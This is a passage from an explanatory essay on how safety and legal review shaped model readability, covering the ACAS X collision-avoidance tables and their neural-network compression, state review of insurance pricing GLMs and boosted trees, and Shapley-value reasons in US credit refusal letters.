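Checking every grid point also leaves gaps, because real aircraft fly between the points and an encounter passes through many of them in turn. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* counts 29,212,664 regions between the points of one ACAS X table. To cover these regions, researchers used the equations of motion to prove when each piece of advice, if pilots followed it, would avoid a near collision. They then compared the results with the table and proved parts of it safe, but also found situations in which following it could end in a near collision.

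The flowcharts are also an example of a model that is readable in form but too large to understand. Each question is trivial, and a flowchart with ten of them would be easy to follow, but Boniol and colleagues needed about 1.5 million lines of code to write theirs out. They checked the program against every entry in the tables and found that it matched, so they know exactly what it does in every listed situation. However, they could not explain it from memory or tell from reading it whether it was a good way to avoid collisions.

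A fixed and testable artifact is therefore not necessarily an understandable one:

| System | Can a person follow the whole calculation? | Can a tester try every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with four questions and three answers each | Yes | Yes, all 81 combinations |
| TCAS rules | With effort, though the reasons for some are lost | No |
| ACAS X table | No | Yes, at every grid point |
| Neural network | No | Only if someone first rounds its inputs to a manageable number of values |

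For a passenger, a complete test may matter more than a readable rule, since she wants the aircraft to avoid the collision and doesn't need an explanation. But a table could give the correct answer for every possible loan applicant and still not help one of them understand why she was refused, or whether the lender should have counted a particular fact against her.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

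The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified aircraft computers of the time. Modern computers could easily hold it, but Julian and colleagues note that certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they looked for a version that would fit in 120 MB on older equipment. The cost of certifying hardware gave engineers a reason to replace a completely checkable table with a network that they couldn't fully check.

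Their first network took up 2.4 MB. They trained it with heavier penalties for errors that could change which action scored best, and the finished network chose a different action from the table at 2.02% of the grid points. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it had 1.27 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table, probably because it gave smoother answers between grid points. But it was 50 times slower than the table, so they divided the work among 45 small networks. These at first had 1.85 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for an updated table, but changes to the training reduced this to 1.45.

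Averages like these can hide dangerous cases. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near collisions to see whether the 45 networks could have led an aircraft into them. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder flying in a straight line. Even so, they usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

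Random simulation rarely finds such cases. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, 1.5 million random encounters produced an average of 0.07 near collisions. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show how many of these near collisions the original table would have avoided. They made their search manageable by rounding the inputs. With rounded inputs, they point out, a network "behaves like a large lookup table". They proved the rounded system safe, under their assumptions, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

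Boniol and colleagues compared five of the small networks with their tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time where the tables called for no action, but only 57% to 70% of the time where they called for a turn. This gap is hard to see in a single accuracy figure because most situations need no action. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the networks may have learned from a different version of the tables. The five tables cover almost 450 million situations, while the table that Julian and colleagues describe covers 120 million. The first large network had reproduced 90% to 94% of the turns in its own table.

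One remedy is to list the network's mistakes. Christensen and colleagues ran networks on every grid point of two simplified, open-source systems and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The computer checks the list first and runs the network only if the situation is not on it. The best networks got at least 97% of the points right, so the lists were short enough for the whole system to fit on existing hardware. This method guarantees correct answers only at the grid points, and the full versions of ACAS X have up to 10,000 times as many situations. The flowcharts are also exact and small, at 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, but they leave out the scores, which the system needs to avoid several aircraft at once.

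Both remedies require a table that lists the right answer for every situation, and most uses of machine learning have nothing like it. Nobody can list every image that a runway camera might record, so a tester has to choose a sample and argue that it is representative.

### European rules for machine learning in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has not banned neural networks or required readable models. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that developers may struggle to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. To compensate, EASA would use other evidence, such as records of how the developer chose the training data, tests of unusual conditions and monitoring after the system enters service. Users and authorities should also receive an explanation suited to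 the safety risk and the setting.

These rules are still being written. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that they cover systems that assist people and systems that share work with people under human oversight, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA published a new draft of its technical guidance in June 2026, but its September paper does not mention the second proposal. An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, AS6983, was also unfinished when Christensen and colleagues wrote in August.

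EASA also holds that an AI tool aviation companies use in their own work may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, they should have to qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. On this reasoning, a mistake in an optimizer like the one behind ACAS X matters less if engineers can find its effects in the finished table. How well they can do this depends on the standard they check the table against. The model omitted parallel runways, for example, and checking the table against that same model would not have revealed the omission.

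## Since the 1990s: insurance pricing models that regulators read before use

US car and home insurers usually calculate prices from tables of multipliers, and most states require them to send those tables to a regulator. A person can read and question such a table, unlike the much larger one in ACAS X. Because insurers have had boosted trees available for years, insurance pricing is a better test than the early credit scorecards of whether legal review keeps models simple.

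### Filing and the rate standard

Each state regulates insurance prices separately. An insurer submits a rate filing, which contains the rules for calculating a premium and the evidence for them. State regulators coordinate their work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose draft manual for its model reviewers lists the main types of state law (NAIC, 2025).

Under prior approval, an insurer must wait for the regulator's consent before charging new rates. Under file and use, it can charge them once it has filed them, and the regulator can object later. Under use and file, it can charge them first and file afterwards. Flex rating generally requires approval only for larger changes, and a few markets require no filing. Except under prior approval, customers may therefore start paying new prices before any regulator has read the rate table.

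State laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate is too high for the coverage provided, and an inadequate one is too low to pay expected claims and expenses. Rates are unfairly discriminatory if customers with the same expected costs pay different prices. A factor that predicts claims can pass this last test even if it raises prices mainly for one racial group, although another law may forbid its use.

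### One premium, factor by factor

Insurers once set the price effect of each factor separately. Most now use a generalized linear model (GLM), a statistical model that estimates all the effects together so that overlapping risks are not counted twice, as scorecard developers also do. In the form that insurers commonly use to predict the number of claims, the formula is

expected claims = t × exp(β₀) × exp(β₁x₁) × exp(β₂x₂) × …

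where t is the share of the year insured, each x is a fact about the customer and each β is a number estimated from past claims. Because the formula multiplies the effects, an insurer can turn each one into an entry in a table. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) notes that a GLM translates easily into a price list if every factor is divided into categories.

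Suppose a model of claim costs gives β values of 0.182 for drivers under 25, −0.105 for low mileage and 0.300 for a poor credit-based insurance score. These become multipliers of 1.20, 0.90 and 1.35. With an invented base price of $400, a customer to whom all three apply would pay $583.20:

| Factor | Multiplier | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|
| Base price | | $400.00 |
| Driver under 25 | 1.20 | $480.00 |
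| Low mileage | 0.90 | $432.00 |
| Poor insurance score | 1.35 | $583.20 |

She would pay $151.20 less without the score. A regulator can demand evidence for the 1.35 multiplier, or reject it, without disputing the others. But if the regulator rejects it, the insurer will probably need to recalculate the others, because the score may overlap with age or mileage and the insurer still has to cover its claims.

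A simple table misses interactions, where the combined effect of two factors differs from the product of their separate effects. Suppose young drivers cost 1.5 times as much as others and powerful cars cost 1.2 times as much, but young drivers of powerful cars cost 2.4 times as much. The two multipliers give only 1.8. The insurer can correct this by adding a third multiplier of 1.33 for that combination. A few such corrections leave the table readable, but 20 factors have 190 possible pairs, and finding the important ones by hand is hard.

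### What reviewers ask for

Committees of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a white paper on reviewing predictive models in 2020, and the full membership did so in April 2021. The paper is advice to state regulators and does not change the law. It covers generalized linear models for personal car and home insurance, and sorts information into four levels by when a reviewer needs it. Reviewers need Level 1 to begin, Level 2 for all but the most basic models, Level 3 if concerns remain, and Level 4 usually only if they have serious doubts about the rates.

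Level 1 includes the data sources, a definition of every variable and statistical tests of each one. At Level 2, the insurer supplies the formula and every number in it, so a reviewer can calculate the result for any real or imaginary customer. At Level 3, it gives a rational explanation of why each variable should raise or lower costs. It lists the variables it considered and rejected only at Level 4.

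*Boosted trees* have no multipliers to read. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) therefore has different questions for them:

| What the reviewer wants to know | GLM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| How does a factor affect the price? | Read its multiplier | Study a plot of its average or Shapley effect |
| Why should it predict claims? | Level 3 explanation | Level 1 explanation |
| How complicated is the model? | List its variables and interactions | Also give the number of trees, their maximum depth and the limits on splitting |
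| Can the reviewer reproduce a price? | Use the formula and its numbers | Use the full set of trees, equivalent if-then rules or a table of every combination |

The insurer should also provide the model's output for five to ten sample customers and show how to reproduce those outputs from the filing.

An insurer can meet these demanding requirements without making the model readable. A GLM with 12 factors of ten categories each needs at most 120 multipliers before any interactions, while a thousand trees with a maximum depth of five can have 32,000 end points. A reviewer with a computer could reproduce any price from the trees, but could not see from a list of them why one customer pays more than another. A table of every combination of categories for the same 12 factors would need a trillion rows. The plots are easier to read, but the NAIC warns that one common type assumes each factor is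 independent of the others.

How readable a model seems also depends on what reviewers compare it with. The white paper describes GLMs as harder to interpret than the older one-factor methods but relatively transparent compared with newer models.

The request for explanations was controversial. An earlier draft had called for a "logical and intuitive" relationship between each variable and cost. In a July 2020 letter, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the change to "rational", because a variable can predict claims well for reasons that are not intuitive. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an industry group, objected in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that the draft would require insurers to show causation, a requirement with no basis in law. The final white paper does not call for proof of causation, but it recommends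 closer scrutiny if an insurer cannot give a rational explanation.

This goes further than the credit rules, which let a lender name a factor without explaining why it matters. But the insurer's explanation goes to the regulator and may never reach the customer.

### Using boosted trees to write the table

An insurer can train boosted trees privately, study the patterns they capture and put the useful ones into a GLM that it files. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) describes a complete procedure for doing this and comes with free software.

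The method begins with boosted trees that predict how many claims each customer will make. To measure the effect of age, the software sets every customer's age to 18, leaves their other details unchanged, runs the trees and averages the predictions. It then repeats this for 19, 20 and so on. The resulting curve shows how the trees' average prediction changes with age.

Next, the software groups ages with similar averages. Suppose the trees predict 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19 claims a year for ages 18 to 21, then 0.15, 0.15 and 0.14 for ages 22 to 24. Two groups would represent these seven ages fairly well. More groups would follow the curve more closely but make the table longer, so the software chooses the number of groups, k, that minimises

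weighted squared error + λ × log(k)

The setting λ controls how heavily the software penalizes longer tables. Because of the logarithm, going from two groups to four adds the same penalty as going from ten to twenty. If one group is best, the factor drops out of the table.

The software then looks for pairs of factors that interact strongly in the trees. For each pair, it subtracts the two separate effects from the joint effect and groups combinations with similar remainders. Finally, it fits a GLM to the original claims records, using the groups and pairs it has chosen. The multipliers therefore come from real claims, and the trees only help decide which factors, groups and interactions the table contains, much as the LLM in CLIPPER proposes rules that software then weights using data.

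Henckaerts and colleagues tested the method on six public sets of car liability policies, ranging from 67,856 to 677,925 policyholders. They report that the GLM closely approximated the boosted trees and beat two other simple substitutes, a linear model and a single tree. This suggests that a readable table can keep most of what the trees learned, at least for this task.

This result has several limitations. The test covered the number of claims, not their cost. In the largest set, 95% of policyholders made no claim, so a model could be badly wrong about a small group without much effect on its average error. The method also gives common values more weight when it forms the groups, so it may represent unusual customers less accurately. An insurer might care about those errors even if the average loss of accuracy is small, because a competitor with a better model could attract the customers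 the insurer overcharges.

Some insurers use the first half of this method. In The Actuary Magazine's *Prize-Winning Paper Tackles Machine Learning Actuarial Models*, Côté says many Canadian insurers prefer gradient boosting, the usual way of building boosted trees, when they use machine learning to predict claims. This doesn't show how many then turn the results into a GLM, or how many US insurers do so.

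The reviewer of such a filing sees the finished table, the data behind it and the statistical tests. The white paper also recommends asking at Level 1 for a brief account of how the insurer developed the model, including any automatic selection of variables, but it does not specifically recommend asking for the discarded trees. The insurer could describe its search in a few sentences, and the reviewer might not learn what other patterns appeared in the trees or why the insurer left them out.

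Even if every multiplier in the table appears to have good evidence behind it, inspecting the search is useful because the strength of that evidence depends partly on how many things the insurer tried, which the table doesn't show. A p-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if the variable has no real effect. The white paper gives the example of a variable with a p-value of 0.001. This is strong evidence if the insurer tested only that variable, but far weaker if it tested 1,000 similar variables and kept the best, since about one useless variable in 1,000 would reach that level by chance.

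### A filing with nonsense in it

Perez and Kloese (2026), who work on NAIC's model review team, demonstrated this problem in *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* They wrote a fake GLM filing for training and discussion, using a million invented records and 100 columns of random answers unrelated to claims. They kept the three columns with the lowest p-values and named them after buying a Fender guitar, a Coldplay ticket and access to an actuarial seminar.

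Two of the three variables passed every statistical test in the filing. The filing omitted the number of variables the supposed insurer had tried, so a reviewer could not have judged how likely it was that two would pass by chance.

The table did make other problems easy to notice. The insurer charged Coldplay fans more, and applied the same surcharge to customers whose ticket purchases it didn't know. Data were missing for 30% of customers, so most of the people paying the surcharge would have been those with missing data. A reviewer could object to that without knowing any statistics. But people can misread even a readable table. The guitar variable was called "New_Fender", which a reader who didn't check the definition could mistake for a car part.

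Perez and Kloese also gave the filing to four AI systems with questions drawn from NAIC's checklist. The systems found between 2 and 14 of the 30 listed problems. After the researchers studied the misses and rewrote the questions, the systems found between 10 and 14. The second result somewhat overstates the systems' ability, because the researchers already knew the answers when they rewrote the questions. The models were from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may do better. Perez and Kloese concluded that AI could help reviewers extract data, write code and summarise documents, but probably should not review a filing by itself.

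Their example was also only 40 pages long, while they say real filings can be thousands of pages.

### Delays and secrecy

Many state insurance departments have no actuaries on staff, so NAIC offers them free technical reviews, though its staff do not approve or reject models. These reviews are scarce. The 2025 draft manual limits them mainly to models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from outside vendors active in at least ten states. A state can normally submit only two new models a month. The draft reserves at least four reviews a month for states that must answer a filing within a short legal deadline, often 30 days. A task force adopted a later version of the manual in November 2025.

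When a filing is incomplete or may break the law, reviewers send objections, which are questions the insurer must answer. NAIC staff expect objections often enough to reserve two further review slots for every new model, and they aim to assess each set of answers within 30 days of receiving it from the state. A filing that needs two rounds could therefore take months, although these are scheduling targets, not measured delays.

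Critics have made opposite complaints about the reviews. The R Street Institute feared that the white paper would lead to stricter reviews of models that had served consumers well. In *Actuaries at Play*, a column in an insurance trade magazine, Hennosy (2022) mocked the white paper as a guide for reviewers who want to appear to understand what they are about to "rubber stamp".

Members of the public often can't settle the argument by reading the filings. Each state decides which parts of a filing to keep confidential, and many of the items on the white paper's list are likely to be trade secrets, according to the paper. NAIC's reports on individual models are for regulators only, and its staff do not publish the list of states that have signed up for reviews.

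Public filings can still be useful to outsiders. In 2013 Allstate filed a car insurance plan in Maryland that would have moved customers gradually from their old prices towards new ones. The state rejected it as discriminatory. In 2020 journalists at The Markup and Consumer Reports analysed the customer data in the filing and found that the plan would have given the largest increases to people already paying high premiums. They could do this because the filing included the old price, new price and calculated risk for individual customers, much more than a table of multipliers would have shown.

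### Did review keep the models simple?

The white paper reports that most predictive models in car and home insurance plans were GLMs. In slides, NAIC (2021) still called GLMs the industry standard, but noted that some companies were filing tree-based models and neural networks, with the neural networks used mostly to score images. Regulators responded by adopting the guidance on trees in summer 2022 and adding guidance in spring 2023 on generalized additive models, which replace some of a GLM's fixed effects with smooth curves (NAIC, 2024). None of these documents gives each model type's share of filings.

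There is some evidence that legal review favours GLMs. Henckaerts and colleagues call them the preferred pricing tool in a strictly regulated industry, and designed their method partly because a GLM is easy to file as a table. This is better evidence than the history of credit scorecards, because insurers now have a practical alternative to GLMs and at least some use it in private.

But insurers also have commercial reasons to use tables, since sales staff can use them easily and experts can adjust a multiplier that looks wrong. Comparing filings in prior-approval states with filings in states that review prices later would help separate the effect of the law from these commercial reasons. Without that comparison, the most defensible conclusion is that review probably encouraged insurers to use GLMs but did not require them to.

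### Credit scores and Colorado's law

Insurers began using credit-based scores widely in the 1990s, even though their pricing tables were readable. A regulator or consumer group can see in the tables that a poor score raises a premium by 35%, but a state that applies only the usual rate standard has little reason to object if people with poor scores make costlier claims. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2007 that the scores predicted car insurance claims and that Black and Hispanic customers were over-represented among people with low scores.

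States that wanted to remove the scores had to restrict them directly. California and Massachusetts do not allow them in car insurance. Washington's insurance commissioner tried to impose a temporary ban, but a judge overturned it in 2022. The argument continues elsewhere. Forvis Mazars' *December 2025 NAIC Related Activity* (2026) records that the Consumer Federation of America presented to regulators on how much credit scores affect home insurance prices.

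A readable table can also include a score bought from another company that keeps its formula secret, much as happened with lenders. NAIC recommends that regulators review such a formula as they would the main model and ask for a list of its inputs. But in its guidance on tree-based models, NAIC accepts that a regulator may not be able to get all the data needed to reproduce a credit score or a score based on how someone drives. In December 2025, an NAIC working group published a draft framework for supervising these outside suppliers, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025).

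NAIC's reviewers do not test whether a model correlates with race or another protected characteristic, or whether it harms one group more than others. The white paper lists both questions as outside its scope. A reviewer can therefore read every multiplier without learning which groups pay more because of them.

In 2021, Colorado barred insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit records and shopping habits, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or several other characteristics. Under the law, unfair discrimination includes practices that correlate with a protected characteristic and harm one group more than differences in insurance costs can justify.

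The state's regulator began with life insurers, which have had to follow governance and documentation rules since 2023, and extended those rules to car and health insurers in 2025. A draft testing rule from 2023 would have had life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approvals and prices between groups. None of this requires a readable model. The draft test would compare outcomes, so an insurer could pass it with boosted trees or fail it with a one-page table.

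Other regulators have mostly chosen guidance on how insurers manage their models. In 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on algorithms and AI that states can issue to insurers (Mitchell Williams, *NAIC 2023 Fall Meeting Summary*, 2023). Two years later, Hilton's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (2025) described regulators as divided over whether to go further with a model law.

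They have also been developing a questionnaire for examining insurers' AI systems. January 2026 notes by NOLHGA (2026), an association of the funds that protect customers of failed life and health insurers, describe a plan to count models with a direct effect on consumers. The proposed definition covers models that "augment or automate decision making related to consumers". Boosted trees that set a premium would clearly meet this definition. An insurer that had used the trees only to write its rate table could argue that they did not, because they would no longer be running when a customer asked for a quote.

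## 2015–2026: machine learning in US lending under the same duty to give reasons

A US lender can start using boosted trees without anyone's approval, whereas an insurer that wants to set prices with them may have to explain them to a state reviewer. But the lender must give reasons to every applicant it refuses. From the mid-2010s, lenders that moved from scorecards to neural networks and boosted trees had to find those reasons without a scorecard's table of points. Some developers restricted the model so that an improvement in an applicant's record could never count against her. Others used Shapley values to choose the reasons from an unrestricted model, though a lender can also combine the two methods.

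### Models that never penalize an improvement

A refusal letter that lists missed payments implies that fewer missed payments would have helped. With a scorecard, anyone can confirm this by reading the points. With an unrestricted neural network, it may be false for some applicants, because a missed payment can raise or lower the score depending on the rest of the record.

Developers can rule this out with a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as one fact gets worse. In a neural network, the simplest way is to forbid negative weights. Suppose part of a network doubles the share of the credit limit in use, adds the number of missed payments, subtracts 1, replaces any negative result with zero and multiplies by 3. An applicant who uses half her limit and has missed no payments gets 0, and one missed payment raises this to 3. For an applicant who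 uses a tenth of his limit, the same missed payment adds only 0.6. The amount a missed payment adds depends on the share of the limit in use, but a missed payment can never lower the result.

With boosted trees, the software applies the constraint while growing each tree. It rejects any split that would give a lower risk to the group with more missed payments. It also limits the values further down both branches so that later splits cannot reverse the order. Because each tree obeys the constraint, their sum does too.

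Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, began promoting a constrained neural network called NeuroDecision in 2018 and advertised that it could supply the reasons lenders need. This is better evidence than the early scorecards that the duty shaped models, because Equifax could have offered an unconstrained network. But constraints also stop a model from learning chance patterns in the training data, so some developers would probably use them even without the duty.

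A constrained model can still be a black box, because a thousand constrained trees are as hard to read as a thousand ordinary ones. The constraint also makes the model less accurate if the real relationship changes direction. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a population with such a reversal. Among people with very new credit files and no serious late payments, risk fell as they used more of their credit limit, up to about 40% of the limit. A constrained model could not learn this pattern. Sudjianto and Burakov built the reversal into the simulation, so it doesn't show that real borrowers behave this way.

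### Choosing reasons with Shapley values

To explain a refusal with Shapley values, a lender starts from a reference, such as an applicant it approved, switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and averages each factor's effect over all possible orders. The formula for factor *j* is

φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (J − |S| − 1)! / J! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where J is the number of factors and S stands for each possible group of factors that leaves out *j*, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the increase in predicted risk when only the factors in S have been switched. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before *j*.

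Suppose that high utilization, meaning heavy use of the available credit limit, adds 0.10 to the risk of default by itself. A recent delinquency, or seriously late payment, adds 0.05 by itself, and the two together add 0.35. With two factors, both fractions are one half:

- Utilization: ½ × 0.10 + ½ × (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.20
- Delinquency: ½ × 0.05 + ½ × (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.15

The shares add up to 0.35, and utilization has the largest. If the lender instead compares the same applicant with someone who also has high utilization but no delinquency, switching utilization changes nothing, so its share is zero. Delinquency accounts for the whole remaining difference of 0.25. The main reason for the refusal is now delinquency, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

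Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure of this kind proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares the refused applicant with an approved profile, calculates Shapley values and reports the factors with the largest values. It also combines related facts, such as several measures of credit history, into a single factor that the lender can name in a letter.

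Combining facts reduces computing. An exact calculation with six factors takes 64 runs of the model for each reference, while 21 factors would take more than 2 million. Combining facts also avoids running the model on impossible applicants. Utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so switching only the balance might produce an applicant who owes $5,000 on a $10,000 limit but has a utilization of 20%. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch balance, limit and utilization together. But the result then shows only that revolving credit, such as credit card borrowing, counted against the applicant. The lender still has to decide whether the letter should cite a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

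The choice of reference is harder to settle. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used an imaginary applicant who was better than 75% of people on every measure. Few real applicants are that good at everything, and many approved applicants are much weaker. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the line between approval and refusal. The procedure allows this, and it is close to one of the two methods in the official commentary on Regulation B.

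Shapley values can also leave an important reason off the list because they split a joint effect between factors. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default. A short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the short history and the high utilization, so a letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilization wrongly, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it.

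A lender could instead rank each factor by how much the risk would fall if that factor alone improved. This method fails when a model adds a penalty for having either of two problems and an applicant has both. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither problem would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice give some guidance about the reference but do not settle how to treat joint effects.

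A longer letter would help in this example, because four reasons would cover all four factors. But real models usually have more factors than the four or so that a letter can usefully list.

The scale can matter too, because averaging log-odds gives a different answer from averaging probabilities, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out. The average of a 50% risk and a 98% risk is 74%, but averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability gives 88%. Two lenders with identical models and reference applicants could therefore calculate different contributions.

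### How stable are the reasons?

FinRegLab, a US research organization, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford on the best-known test of commercial explanation tools for lending. They found that some tools gave reliable information about both simple and complex models, but no tool was best at every task.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the reference matters. They simulated the credit files, so they knew the exact formula for default and could compare the reasons from their model, a set of boosted trees, with those the formula would give. In each of five runs, they trained the trees on 100,000 files, set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and examined 400 refusals. They grouped the facts in the files into six factors: revolving credit, delinquency, age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, instalment debt and public records. They compared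 each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed.

When they replaced the trees with the true formula but kept the same 50 people, the leading reason changed for 6.8% of applicants. Training the trees with different software changed it for 3% to 6%. The choice of the 50 people had a much larger effect. At first they had picked these at random from those who had just passed. When they instead picked the 50 whom the trees treated as most similar to the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32%.

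One of these applicants had used 53% of her $30,809 credit limit and had an account at least 90 days overdue. The contributions below are in log-odds, and a positive number counts against her.

| | The applicant | 50 random people who just passed | 50 similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Average number of accounts 90 or more days overdue | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
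| Average age of oldest account, in months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of delinquency | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of file age | | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, all six factors | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used as much of their credit as she did, so her utilization could not explain why they passed and she failed. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late at some point, so their lower utilization explained more of the difference. Both accounts are accurate, but she might respond to the first by catching up on the overdue account and to the second by paying down her cards. Sudjianto and Burakov chose her because the change was unusually large, so most people in the 32% would have seen a smaller one.

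In the comparison with the random group, the second-largest reason is the age of her credit file. Her oldest account is more than 24 years old, while the group's oldest accounts averaged less than seven. Sudjianto and Burakov built another reversal into the population, making older files riskier among people with high utilization. The trees learned this, so a letter that listed the age of her file would accurately describe the model but make no sense to her. A monotonic constraint would have stopped the trees from counting a long history against her, but it would also have made them wrong about this population.

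These results create a legal difficulty for a lender that prefers the similar group. The lender's results must be substantially similar to those of one of the commentary's two methods, and the method based on applicants who just passed is much closer to the random group. A method that changes the leading reason for a third of refusals would be hard to defend as substantially similar, although the proportion could be quite different in real data. The commentary does not discuss Shapley values for combined factors.

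Sudjianto and Burakov also applied their methods to 9,443 real records of home-equity borrowers, counting as refused anyone who fell below a cutoff they had chosen. Delinquency was the leading reason for 39% of these refusals, and revolving debt for 32%. The researchers had no actual refusal letters to compare with these reasons.

A stated reason can also accurately describe how the model scored an applicant without identifying what made her risky. Suppose a lender puts an applicant's risk of default at 10% based on everything except her card debt, and at 20% once it includes the debt. That increase is the information the card debt adds. In the simulation, revolving credit contributed an average of 0.42 to the gap between refused applicants and those who just passed, but it added only 0.19 to what the rest of their records already showed about their risk of default. People under financial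 stress tend to have late payments, many credit applications and full credit cards at the same time, so much of the information overlaps. US law requires lenders to say which factors the model used, and they can do that correctly without knowing how much information each factor added.

Another source of instability is chance in training. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 sets of boosted trees on the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. The models were almost equally good at separating people who defaulted from people who didn't. Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 inputs in each model by the total size of their Shapley values.

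The most and least important inputs kept nearly the same rank across the 100 models. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. The ranks of inputs in the middle varied much more. An indicator that a customer had carried a balance in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

Lin and Wang also calculated Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that is 1 when they are identical and near 0 when there is no agreement. The result was 0.9775, but W adds up the squared distances of the inputs from the middle of the ranking, so the ones that always come near the top or bottom count most. Some inputs were almost bound to come last. For instance, only two of the 30,000 customers were eight months behind in April, and the indicator for that was last in every model.

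The study ranked inputs by their importance across all customers, so it does not show how often an individual's reasons would change. An input that ranks 30th overall can still be the main reason for one person's refusal. The study may also exaggerate the instability, because Lin and Wang made each possible value of each month's repayment status a separate yes-or-no input. A lender that combined these inputs into one factor called "payment history" might get much steadier reasons. Still, a lender that retrains its model every few months could give different reasons to two people with the same record only because the random seed changed.

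### The regulator's guidance, 2020–2025

The CFPB changed its position on complex models twice in five years, although the law on notices did not change. In 2020 the director of its fair lending office wrote in a blog post that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" for AI. By 2022, under a new administration, the agency had added a warning that the post did not fully describe the notice rules, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022).

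The CFPB set out its stricter view in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A lender could not use a complex algorithm if this left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model was no defence. In an endnote, the agency said that lenders had to be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

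Read strictly, the circular would have ruled out some black-box models. It was the closest US credit regulators came to requiring a test of faithfulness, but it did not define the test. Shapley values illustrate why that would have been hard. A lender can calculate them exactly from the model and confirm that they add up to the difference between two applicants' scores, but this does not establish that the lender chose a suitable applicant for the comparison.

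In September 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular, which warned lenders against giving vague reasons. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, the CFPB said, a letter giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender used her profession to predict her future earnings. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as well. The lender would likely need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods he bought. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit limits partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

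This guidance is in tension with the practice of combining facts. If a lender combines all of a customer's purchases into one factor, the calculation is manageable and the reasons are steadier, but the factor's name may be too broad for the letter. If the lender keeps every type of shop separate, the effect may be divided among so many factors that none of them reaches the top four.

Both circulars were policy statements that created no legal duties of their own. The CFPB withdrew them on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official commentary. A lender must therefore still give accurate principal reasons. But the agency no longer has an explicit position that a lender must validate a post-hoc explanation, so anyone challenging an unvalidated explanation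 would have to argue from the general requirement of accuracy.

### Discrimination claims after July 2026

Under Regulation B's former effects test, a lender whose model disproportionately harmed a protected group had to show that the model met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet. This gave lenders using boosted trees a reason to train several versions and look for one that predicted nearly as well with smaller differences between groups.

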